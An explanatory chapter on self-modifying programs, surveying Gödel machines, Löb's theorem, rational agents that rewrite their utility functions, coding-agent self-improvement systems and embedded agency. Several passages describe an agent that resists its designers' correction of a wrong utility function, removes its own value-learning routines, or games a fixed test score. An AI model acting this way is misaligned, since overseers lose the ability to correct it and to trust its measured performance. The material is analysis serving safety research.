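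### How much does the obstacle matter?

The obstacle affects only programs that have to justify their successors by proof. A bounded-optimal program doesn't have to justify anything, and human programmers rarely prove that their changes are improvements, so critics see the obstacle as a product of one design. They add that a program can choose rewrites that are easy to check. For instance, it could group the possible states of the world into a few hundred classes, list every transition between classes that the new code could cause, and check that none leads to a bad class. This is a finite calculation about particular code, and engineers already verify complicated software by similar methods.

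The best reply is that a program may be able to check its immediate successor line by line, but it can't check the millionth, which a much more capable program will design on principles that nobody knows yet. It can only argue that each program in the chain will approve safe successors because each one reasons correctly, and Löb's theorem blocks that argument. Fallenstein and Soares add that the procrastination paradox requires only trust in a successor's reasoning, which need not consist of formal proofs. The paradox's return in Christiano's system supports them. A sceptic can answer that the paradox also requires an endless future, which no real machine has.

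Another proposal is to keep the verifier fixed and let the program change everything else. In the suggester-verifier design, the designers could exempt the suggester from the proof requirement, so that a mail sorter could install a better suggester. The original guarantee would still hold as long as the suggester can't tamper with the verifier. This seems sufficient for a program that stays on one machine. It doesn't help a program that needs to replace the verifier. Nor does it help one that needs to spread itself over many computers with a quite different architecture, which Fallenstein and Soares expect some machines to do.

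A fixed verifier will also miss some improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* extends its result about single updates to a verifier that only has to pick one improvement from any list that contains one. The same kind of update, which is good only if the verifier rejects it, makes this verifier fail too when every other item on the list is a copy of the current program. A verifier that accepts only sound proofs will err by rejecting the good program, so it misses a performance gain but does no harm.

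The strongest case for something like proof comes from the number of rewrites. If a program makes a billion rewrites and each has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, we should expect about 1,000 corruptions. For a 99% chance of none, the risk per rewrite has to be about 1 in 10^11. A valid proof can cover all the cases at once, while testing would take about 300 billion independent trials without a failure to give 95% confidence that the risk is that low.

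A reader of Payor's post suggested allowing a small risk that shrinks with each rewrite, so that the total stays low however many there are. If the limit is 0.5% for the first rewrite and halves for each one after it, the total never exceeds 1%. But the limit for the thirtieth rewrite is about 1 in 10^11. Payor replied that this leaves open why anyone should trust the distribution the probabilities come from. A similar question applies to the axioms used in proofs. If a billion rewrites all depend on the same false axiom about the hardware, they can all fail together even if every proof is valid.

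## What happens when a program rewrites itself without proof?

In the worst case, a tiny early mistake can cause a program that rewrites itself without proof to lose all the utility it could still gain. But the option to rewrite itself does not harm a perfectly rational program that correctly predicts the effects of each rewrite and evaluates them with its current utility function. Because proofs are so hard to find, real self-modifying programs rely on tests instead. Several have become much better at coding this way, but a program that keeps every change that raises its test score also keeps many that make it worse.

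### A perfect agent that may rewrite itself

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that choose both an action and the policy that will choose the next action at every step. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function, which determines its next policy. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies utility n steps away by γ^n, where the discount factor γ is less than 1. If γ is 0.99, an agent that receives a utility of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

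Suppose a mail sorter scores 0.7 per step, for a total of 70. It discovers that it can replace its utility function with one that always equals 1, after which it would have no reason to sort anything. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which evaluate this rewrite differently:

| Agent | Utility function it uses for the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of rewriting | Value of not rewriting |
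|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | The present one | 100 | 70 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 70 | 70 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have then | 0.7 | 70 |

The hedonistic agent makes the rewrite and might afterwards care only about staying switched on. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that a rewrite will change what it does, so it is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that after the rewrite it would sort letters for only one more step, so it declines.

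The main theorem is that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would act badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept some chance of occurring, so choosing this successor has a lower expected value than keeping the present policy. An optimal policy therefore never picks it. The same argument applies to each successor it does pick.

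An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), showed that agents that rewrite themselves only for a strict gain do not change their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues dropped this restriction. Their agent may choose freely between equally good options, and its rewrites are still harmless. A successor may be useless in situations that the agent's own choices never lead to, but those situations don't occur.

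The theorem requires no proof search and avoids the Löbian obstacle because it assumes that the agent already knows the exact value of every option. It also assumes that neither utility nor the agent's beliefs depend on which code is running, so it does not cover rewrites that save time or memory.

A realistic agent protects its utility function even if the designer specified it wrongly. If the sorter earns a unit for each letter that leaves the machine, regardless of the bin, it will resist a correction that makes its score depend on the bin. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may remove its own routines for exploring, or for learning what its designers want, if these lower its expected score.

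### Small mistakes that grow

No real program chooses perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model but lets the agent be slightly wrong in one of four ways. The table gives the most the agent can lose from step t onwards, with step t given the same weight that the agent gave step 1. In the examples, ε is 0.01 and the correct discount factor is 0.99, so the agent has 100 units to lose.

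| Agent | Its fault | Limit on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-optimizer | Its choices are up to ε worse than the best | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, 0.027 at step 100, 1.5 at step 500, 100 from step 918 |
| ε-misaligned | Its utility function is wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 |
| ε-ignorant | Its probabilities for the next percept are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)) | 99.5 |
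| Impatient | Its discount factor γ is lower than the correct one, γ* | About (2γ*^k − 1)/(1−γ*) | 42, if it uses 0.98 |

In the last row, k is the number of steps it takes for the agent's own weights to halve. The "ε-ignorant" agent understands rewriting and is wrong only about its surroundings. It is unrelated to the ignorant agent of Everitt and colleagues.

Only the first limit depends on t. An agent that chooses perfectly on slightly false information never adopts a successor that looks worse to it, so rewriting adds nothing to its loss. That loss can still be very large from the first step. In one example from the paper, two actions look equally safe to the agent, but one has a 2% chance at each step of ending all further utility. With the numbers above, an agent that always takes the riskier action loses about 67 of its 100 units.

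The limit for the ε-optimizer has a short derivation. At step 1, the agent gives a loss of δ from step t onwards a weight of only γ^(t−1). An agent whose total shortfall at step 1 is at most ε must therefore satisfy

γ^(t−1) × δ ≤ ε, so δ ≤ ε / γ^(t−1)

If γ is 0.99, this limit doubles about every 69 steps until it reaches 100. If γ is 0.9, the limit reaches its maximum of only 10 units by step 67.

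Some agents do lose nearly this much. A sorter could handle every letter correctly for 917 steps, passing control each time to a slightly different successor, and then do nothing forever. Seen from step 1, everything after step 917 is worth just under 0.01, so the first program counts as an ε-optimizer. Valued from step 918, however, the sorter loses all 100 units it could have earned. The limit also applies only to the average over possible outcomes, so an ε-optimizer could lose 99 units almost immediately after a percept that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring.

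A fixed program could do the same by counting its steps and stopping after 917. Tětek and colleagues in effect exclude this case by assuming that a fixed agent's error is at most ε in every situation it might reach. They assume this of a self-modifying agent only at the start, since later rewrites may replace whatever kept the error small. Their result therefore shows that a guarantee about the first program does not extend to its successors, not that rewriting itself makes an agent error-prone.

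The exponential growth comes from discounting. In a finite life without discounting, a loss at any step would count in full at step 1 and could never exceed ε. The late losses hardly matter if the designer really cares a hundred times less about events 460 steps away, but they do matter if the designer added the discount factor only to make the calculation manageable, which Tětek and colleagues consider likely. They also assume, pessimistically, that the agent can make any rewrite at any time, that no human ever corrects it, and that its errors may be the worst possible within the limit. Real errors would probably be more random. An agent that knew it was unreliable might be more cautious about rewriting, but its reasoning about its own reliability would contain errors too.

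"Bounded-rational" and "bounded-optimal" have different meanings in this work. An ε-optimizer comes within ε of the best that any policy could do with unlimited computing. A bounded-optimal program is the best that its machine can run, which may be much worse. If the best program for a small sorter scores 0.5 per step and a perfect agent would score 1, the program starts 50 units short, and the limit in the table reaches 100 by step 70, which is too loose to be useful. The program is still bounded-optimal, because no other program on the machine has a higher total. With this discount factor, though, even a bounded-optimal program would give up everything after step 917 to gain 0.01 units at step 1.

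### Undoing changes that did not help

A program can try a change and keep it only if the program performs better afterwards. Schmidhuber and his co-workers built learning programs on this principle in the 1990s, using what they called the success-story algorithm. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes how, at certain checkpoints, the algorithm undoes any series of self-modifications that was not followed by a higher long-term rate of reward.

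For example, a sorter earns 200 units in its first 1,000 seconds. It then makes change A and earns 150 units in the next 500 seconds. It makes change B and earns 100 units in the 500 seconds after that. At second 2,000, the rates are:

- since change B: 100/500 = 0.20 units per second
- since change A: 250/1,000 = 0.25 units per second
- since the start: 450/2,000 = 0.225 units per second

The rate since B is lower than the rate since A, so the algorithm undoes B. The rate since A is higher than the rate since the start, so the algorithm keeps A at least until the next checkpoint.

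Before rewriting itself, a Gödel machine compares two possible futures, only one of which will happen. The success-story algorithm compares two past periods, which takes almost no computation but proves much less. Change B may have been good but followed by a bad batch of mail. The algorithm can restore the old code, but not the reward the program lost in the meantime. The method also works only if no rewrite can damage the record of past changes or the routine that undoes them.

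### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A program that can repeat its tests doesn't have to judge a change by a single period of operation. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this advantage to coding agents, which are programs built around a language model, a neural network that produces text. A coding agent gives the model a task and tools, then carries out the commands the model writes. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the ordinary code around the model, including the tools, instructions and order of work. Changing this code is itself a coding task, so an agent that becomes better at coding should also become better at improving itself.

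The machine keeps an archive, which at first contains a single simple agent with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has five steps:

1. The machine picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's tests and suggests a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more, up to 200 for the most promising children.
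5. Every child that still works joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves 20% but has no children gets 0.047, so the machine is almost as likely to choose it.

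Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic checks. SWE-bench tasks require repairs to existing software projects, and Polyglot tasks require new code in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, it started at 14.0% and reached 38.0%. They also tried versions of the machine with parts removed or changed:

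| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the second row, the agents improve but the agent that modifies them stays the same. That version still achieved about 60% of the full gain on both benchmarks, so a good part of the progress did not depend on self-improvement in the strict sense. The archive mattered more, because it lets the machine go back to any earlier agent instead of continuing from a bad change. Only 51% of the children in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code, and only 32.5% could in the run without an archive. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a rule that accepted only immediate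 gains would have rejected both.

Tests are noisy, and choosing the highest of many scores makes the winner look better than it is. If 80 agents all had a true success rate of 50% and each attempted 200 tasks, the luckiest would probably score 58% or 59%. Something like this may have happened on Polyglot. When Zhang and colleagues tested the best agent on the full benchmark, its success rate fell from 38.0% to 30.7%. The first agent's rate hardly changed, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared.

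The rest of the gain seems real, though uneven. The best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark, about twice the first agent's 14.2%, although the search had never used those tasks. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent solved 19.0%. But when Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the agent that the machine found on Polyglot, it scored 36.8%, barely above the first agent's 35.6% with the same model. Many of its changes may have helped only with the model used in the search.

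### Which version is worth improving?

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Wang and colleagues, a group that includes Schmidhuber, tested this assumption. Across the agents in a finished search, they measured the correlation between the score that guided the search and the best score reached by any of an agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would mean that an agent's score predicts its descendants' best score perfectly, and 0 that it doesn't help at all. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. They also tested SICA, a similar system from 2025. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes SICA as always using its best agent to write the next change. Its correlations were 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot.

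Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by its whole family. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests and its three children pass 20 each. Agent B passes only 24, but its children pass 30, 33 and 33. The family of A has passed 90 of 240 tests, or 37.5%, and the family of B 120 of 240, or 50%. The machine is therefore more likely to ask B for another child, even though A has the higher score. This measure had a correlation of 0.78 with later success on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. (Wang and colleagues left the most closely related test results out of the calculation, so that the measure would not be predicting itself.)

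With the same starting agent and an allowance of up to 800 test results each, the systems ended as follows:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks (start 40.0%) | Polyglot (start 20.3%) | Processor hours, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 |

SICA hit repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 test results, so its 50.0% there is based on less than half of the results it was allowed. On 60 tasks, the difference between 53.3% and 56.7% is two tasks, which could easily be luck. The saving in computing time is more convincing. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench that both groups used, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised its agent's success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the rate rose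 from 34.8% to 40.1%, or about 11 tasks. The best comparable human-designed agent solved 39.6%, one task fewer.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a program could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine if it knew the true value of every agent's family, meaning the expected score of the best agent the family will eventually contain. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score counts, that tests are repeatable, that each rewrite uses one unit of a fixed budget, and that proofs use no resources. These assumptions remove most of what makes a Gödel machine's problem hard, since a Gödel machine has only one life, earns reward throughout it, and must spend time on proofs. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also only estimates the family values that the theorem assumes are known.

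### How much evidence is enough?

These systems search for one good agent, and a bad child does little harm because the archive keeps its parent. A program that replaces itself while it is in use needs a stricter rule. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that limits the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement. In one of the paper's simulations, a program without this rule chose how finely to divide an interval for a numerical calculation. It screened each change with eight quick tests and kept those that looked better. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, it took 40 rounds or fewer to accept a change that brought no improvement.

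The rule works like a bet that the candidate is better than the current version. The program starts with a stake of 1. It might multiply the stake by 1.5 whenever only the candidate passes a test, and by 0.5 whenever only the current version does. The program accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 40, which takes at least ten tests that only the candidate passes. If the candidate is no better, the stake does not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 40 is at most 1 in 40.

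To control the total risk, the kth candidate gets an allowance of

α_k = δ / (k × (k + 1))

and has to raise the stake to 1/α_k. These allowances add up to at most δ, however many candidates there are. If δ is 5%, the first candidate gets 2.5%, the tenth gets 0.045% and the hundredth about 0.0005%. A shrinking allowance of this kind came up earlier as a way to approve successors without proof, with the objection that somebody has to justify the probabilities. Here they come from the random choice of test tasks, so they are valid for those tasks and no others.

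This approach requires many tests. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough with a simpler test of the same kind. For a 90% chance of accepting a change that adds 5 percentage points, the formula gives about 9,500 paired tests for the first candidate and 20,100 for the hundredth. For a change that adds one point, it gives about 236,000 for the first candidate. Fewer may be enough, but the Darwin Gödel Machine gave its agents at most 200 tasks in the SWE-bench search.

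*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, November 2026) compared several rules for accepting changes, using agents that could rewrite their prompts, memory and workflow. Each agent had 30 rounds and 200 examples for deciding which changes to keep, and a further 300 examples measured the true effect. The table averages results across three benchmarks and two language models.

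| Rule for accepting a change | Final gain, in points | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Largest drop along the way, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE, which limits the risk of each change separately | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| The rule of Wu and colleagues, in its more lenient version | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST, the new rule | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

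Wu and colleagues' rule limits the chance of accepting even one bad change. It was very safe but accepted only three changes across all the runs, and a second version accepted none, because almost no change can pass so strict a test with 200 examples. TRUST is less strict because it limits the expected share of bad changes among those accepted, and it counts a change as bad only if it lowers performance by at least a chosen margin. In these experiments the limit was 30% and the margin 10 points, so the theorem would have permitted much worse results than those in the table.

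The guarantee also depends on an assumption about how much reusing the same examples inflates the scores. Gao and colleagues correct for this but do not know how to determine the right size of the correction from data. Without the correction, 23% of the accepted changes on one benchmark brought no improvement, compared with 10% when the correction was at its usual setting.

The crude rule finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST on average, a gap small enough to be chance, even though nearly half the changes it accepted brought no improvement on the 300 further examples. It also accepted far more of the good changes. Rough tests may therefore be good enough when it is acceptable for a program to get worse for a while, but there is more reason to use stricter tests if the program has to work reliably at every moment or if nobody can reverse its changes.

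### The parts that stay fixed

Schmidhuber's original design lets the program rewrite any of its software, including the proof searcher. All the systems in the table below have some part that they cannot rewrite.

| System | What it can rewrite | What it cannot rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, instructions and workflow | The language model, the upkeep of the archive, the choice of parents |
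| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The same | The language model, the search through families of agents |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | A model, its training procedure or the code for a task | The evaluator, access to test data, the acceptance rule, the record of risk already used |
| TRUST | Prompts, memory, routing and workflow | The language model, the process that proposes changes, the acceptance rule |

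Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the tests staying fixed. A certificate issued under one set of tests does not justify changing those tests, which needs a separate argument. Their design is therefore close to the suggester-verifier agent with a fixed verifier, except that it uses statistics instead of proofs.

Other projects let programs change more. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent replaces parts of its own code while it is running, and Live-SWE-Agent develops new tools in the middle of a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent and a newer system, Hyperagents, make the modification procedure editable too. This brings them closer to the original Gödel machine, but they don't require proof, so a bad rewrite could also damage the procedure that would have to repair it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026),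 which appeared in August, continues work on the more restricted designs.

### What tests can show about the long run

A test can reveal things that no proof from the program's axioms would. For example, the earlier Gödel machine made itself slower because its axioms were wrong about memory reads, and a simple timing test would have caught the mistake. Tests can also evaluate changes whose value depends on the quirks of a large neural network, for which nobody knows how to write useful axioms.

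Tests cover only what happens while they run. A sorter that works for 917 steps and then stops forever passes every test of 900 steps, and passing a million such tests would give its designer no evidence about step 918. A longer test would catch this program but not one that fails after the longer test ends. The designer could also inspect the code for anything that depends on the date or the step count, which would be a small move back towards proof.

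A rewrite that changes how the program improves itself is harder to test, because its value lies in later rewrites. A Gödel machine's target theorem takes all of these into account, but a coding score ignores them. This omission matters because Wang and colleagues found that coding scores correlate only weakly with later improvement. Their own measure, which is based on an agent's family of descendants, is better, but it provides little information about a new agent until the machine has produced and tested its children.

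More evidence doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. If a mail sorter is always tested on the same 200 letters, it could store the 200 answers in a table and score 100% without sorting real mail any better. Using new letters for every test would expose this. But if the tests measure only letters sorted per minute, a rewrite that speeds up the rollers and tears one letter in twenty will pass no matter how many new letters are used. Even the strictest statistical rule will only make it more certain that the score has gone up. If each accepted version runs the rollers a little faster, the damage grows with every rewrite. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark for their own system omits something people care about, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the omission worse over many generations. They reported no harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran in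 isolated environments with strict time limits.

Keeping the tests outside the program lets the owner of the sorter add torn envelopes to the score at any time, and the next round of rewrites will have to take them into account. A realistic agent, as Everitt and colleagues describe it, would try to prevent that correction because torn envelopes do not matter under its current utility function.

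## What changes when the program is part of the world it acts on?

If a program is part of the world it acts on, the world can change or destroy its code, and the program can alter the machine that runs it. Rewriting its own code is then an action on the world like any other. A designer can still ask which starting program would do best, but the answer depends on the laws of that world instead of on a machine with fixed properties. The definitions of a bounded-optimal program and a Gödel machine exclude these possibilities, because in both the machine is outside the environment and exchanges only percepts and actions with it.

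### Where the definitions separate program and world

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare this arrangement to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can alter the player's brain. Wyeth and Hutter call such an agent a Cartesian dualist, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.

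In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the environment affects the agent only through percepts. The architecture M runs the program the same way at every step, so nothing in the environment can slow M down or corrupt its memory.

As a result, a program's value under Russell and Subramanian's definition depends only on which actions it produces and when. Suppose two mail sorters send the same letters to the same bins at the same moments while both are running, and each handles 70% of the mail correctly. One of them fills its spare time with pointless calculations, which heat the processor. At each step there is a 1% chance that the heat will permanently wipe its memory. Over 100 steps it works for about 63 on average, so it scores 0.44 instead of 0.70. The definition gives both programs 0.70 because it doesn't account for the heat.

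A Gödel machine can change all its software but not its hardware. A fixed function F determines the contents of its memory at each step:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

Env appears in the formula because the machine receives inputs. In the design Schmidhuber describes in detail, these arrive in the variable x, only after a program requests them. A rewrite may overwrite everything except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and x. The machine relies on this protection. For example, check() waits for the clock to pass t1 before it starts a rewrite, so if something outside the machine set the clock back, the rewrite would start later than the proof assumed.

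### An environment that can change the program

Orseau and Ring removed the separation in two steps. They began with a *space-embedded* agent, whose code and memory lie in the environment. At each step the current program π proposes an action and a successor, as their self-modifying agent outside the environment does. But now the environment determines which program runs next. It may install the proposed successor, a damaged copy or something quite different. The value of π after a history h is

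V(π, h) = Σ over a of π(a) × Σ over π″ of ρ(π″ | h, a) × [γ × u(h′) + V(π″, h′)]

Here a is everything π writes, including its proposed successor, and π″ is the program the environment installs. The history h′ is h with a and π″ added. The formula has no separate percepts because the environment can write any information directly into π″.

A space-embedded agent can die, a possibility Ring and Orseau had already raised in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by studying environments that can read and write an agent's program. The agent can also, in principle, predict changes to its code, for instance that its owners will give it new sensors. Orseau and Ring argue that a Gödel machine cannot do this. The nearest it could come is a special arrangement in which outsiders submit new code with a proof that the code is better, and the machine checks the proof before adopting the code.

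An environment that can read an agent's code can base rewards on it. For every agent that learns from rewards, there is an environment that gives this agent 0 at every step and gives every other agent 1. Orseau and Ring conclude that no agent that learns from rewards does as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. The agent cannot avoid this by rewriting itself, because the environment can read its code at the start and store it.

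Ordinary environments can also defeat any agent. Suppose an agent must open a red or a green door. In one world the red door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the green door to nothing, and in another world the rewards are reversed. Whichever door the agent opens, in one of these worlds it would have done better by opening the other. The agent loses in that world because of what it does, whereas in Orseau and Ring's example no behaviour helps, because the environment responds to the code itself.

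A designer can still choose a best program for a given range of environments. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and each has its own hostile environment, which occurs with a probability of 0.0001. Each candidate then loses an average of 0.0001 units per step. The loss is the same for all of them, so it does not change their ranking. The ranking could change if some programs were more likely than others to meet their hostile environments.

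### An environment that runs the program

A space-embedded agent still has an outside helper, an unlimited computer that works out instantly what its program does. Orseau and Ring's next step removes this helper. The environment itself computes a *space-time-embedded* agent, just as physical laws determine what happens in a real processor. Their final definition is

V(h) = Σ over π′ of ρ(π′ | h) × [γ × u(h′) + V(h′)]

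π* = argmax of V(π) over all programs π of at most b bits

The history h now consists of the successive contents of the agent's part of the world, starting with its first program. Adding the new contents π′ to h gives h′. There is no longer a separate factor for the program's choices, because ρ covers everything that happens, including the agent's computing. A time limit is unnecessary because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets.

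The only remaining limit is b, the maximum length of the first program. Without it, the best first program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret b as the number of bits that the programmers are willing to write. Once the first program is running, the agent can grow as large as its world allows.

They illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The designer chooses the initial contents of a square of b cells, and the cells outside it may start in any state. The square contains a pattern called the heart. Utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 once it is not.

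The danger comes from gliders, small patterns that move one cell diagonally every four steps. If b is 10,000, the square measures 100 by 100 cells, and a glider that enters at a corner could reach a heart in the centre after about 200 steps. Suppose 1,000 steps count equally and there is a 50% chance that such a glider comes. A starting pattern that does nothing has a value of

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60

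If another pattern stops the glider nine times out of ten, its value is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.96

The best pattern may have to detect and react to what is coming, which could require considerable intelligence. In an empty grid, the best pattern needs no intelligence, because a heart made of four live cells in a square stays unchanged forever.

The agent doesn't have to stay in its square. The heart may drift across the grid, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may blur or vanish after the first few steps. Orseau and Ring therefore describe the later "programs" in the formula as a window onto the part of the world that determines utility. The window could cover the whole grid, for instance if utility were the total number of live cells.

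### Can a Gödel machine improve its own hardware?

Schmidhuber sees no reason why a Gödel machine should not augment its own hardware, and his example is the machine that spends 10 of its 100 years building faster computers. Orseau and Ring count it as an advantage of their own model that an agent can improve the device that runs it. A Gödel machine, they write, can neither predict nor control such effects under its current definition. Which claim is right depends on the change to the hardware:

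| Change | What the machine's axioms must describe | Does Schmidhuber's detailed design allow for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Build a separate computer and exchange data with it | How the new computer responds to outputs | Yes |
| Run the same processor faster | A world that changes less during each step | Yes |
| Install a processor that works differently | How F depends on which processor is present | No, but a designer could add it |
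| Prevent heat from damaging the memory | How the chance of an error depends on temperature | Only in part |

Schmidhuber's own example belongs in the first row. The machine's outputs can affect its environment, so if its environment axioms are strong enough, it can prove that building a computer will bring more reward. The original machine keeps running at its old speed and receives the rewards as inputs.

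The second row is less obvious. Suppose a machine runs a billion steps a second and its best sorting rule takes 7 billion steps. Letters arrive every 6 seconds, or every 6 billion steps, so the rule is always late. If the machine uses a robot arm to double its processor's speed, the rule still takes 7 billion steps, but letters now arrive every 12 billion steps, so the rule finishes in time. The hardware axioms remain true because they describe what happens in one step. To the machine, it is as if the world had slowed down, and the environment axioms can describe that. Schmidhuber's utility function already allows for actions that lengthen the machine's life, which he counts in steps.

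Orseau and Ring are right about the third row. Under one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the number marking the current instruction goes up by 1 at each step unless there is a jump. If a new processor carries out two instructions per step, the number goes up by 2 and the axiom is false. The machine would deduce in advance that the new processor was no faster than the old one, so it would have no reason to buy it. If a technician installed the processor anyway, the machine's observations would contradict its axioms, and it could then prove any target theorem.

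A designer could prevent this by writing different axioms. F takes the state of the environment as one of its arguments, so it could include a rule such as "while the socket holds processor B, carry out two instructions per step". Schmidhuber also suggests giving probabilities to hardware errors, and a designer could make those probabilities depend on temperature. Orseau and Ring's criticism therefore applies to the published design, but does not rule out a machine that acts on proofs and can reason about its own hardware.

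The designer would have to foresee every physical effect that matters. Orseau and Ring's definition still needs the same knowledge, but puts it in ρ, the universe we live in, and they acknowledge that we have very little insight into ρ. Their formula also defines only which starting program would do best. That program might benefit from a cooler processor without predicting anything about it, whereas a Gödel machine has to find a proof.

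### Rewriting oneself and acting on the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside, can hold the whole game in his mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined inputs and outputs, is smaller than her world, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her.

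For an agent like Emmy, a future self is "just another part of the environment". Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. All changes also have the same status in Orseau and Ring's final formula. A mail sorter might become faster by rewriting its code, switching on a fan or asking a technician for a better processor, and all three affect its value only through ρ.

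A Gödel machine needs a proof before it runs a switchprog, but its problem solver can send ordinary outputs without one. This is safe for the code as long as outputs cannot alter the machine's memory. In the real world, though, the solver might send a technician a message that leads to a software update, and check() would never examine the new code. To prevent this, the machine would have to prove something about every output that might lead to a change in its code, and a sorter with a deadline of a few seconds might not have time.

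The separation also gives a Gödel machine a clear way to compare its options. The target theorem compares two cases that differ only in whether the machine's switch bit is set to 1 or 0, with the environment left as it is. Demski and Garrabrant show what can go wrong without such a rule. Suppose an agent knows its own code and can take $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", for some values of x and y. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes $5. Otherwise it takes $10.

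Let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". If P has a proof and the agent searches long enough to find it, the agent takes $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove P, so it takes $5.

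A Gödel machine avoids this trap because its target theorem compares two constructed states and contains no "if I switch". But the two states differ in only one bit, and that may be the wrong comparison if the environment contains a copy of the machine. Suppose two identical machines each earn 3 units if neither makes a certain rewrite and 1 unit if both do. If only one makes it, that machine earns 4 and the other earns 0. Making the rewrite earns a machine one more unit whatever the other does, so both can prove the target theorem and end up with 1 unit each. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent in this position should treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do.

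Rewriting still differs from other actions in some practical ways. A program can have an exact description of its own code and change it in a fraction of a second, while its description of the rest of the world is less exact and changing that world usually takes longer. A bad rewrite may also disable the part of the program that would have corrected the mistake. Treating the successor as part of the environment doesn't make it easier to trust. Fallenstein and Soares showed, in a model based on formal logic, that the Löbian obstacle also arises for embedded agents like Orseau and Ring's.

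### Is choosing the first program still bounded optimality?

Orseau and Ring's definition has the same form as bounded optimality. It selects the highest-scoring program from a finite set of starting programs, and the score includes everything that happens after the program starts. The chosen program does not have to reason about itself. Unlike bounded optimality, the definition has no separate machine M, because the laws of the world determine both what the program computes and what its actions achieve.

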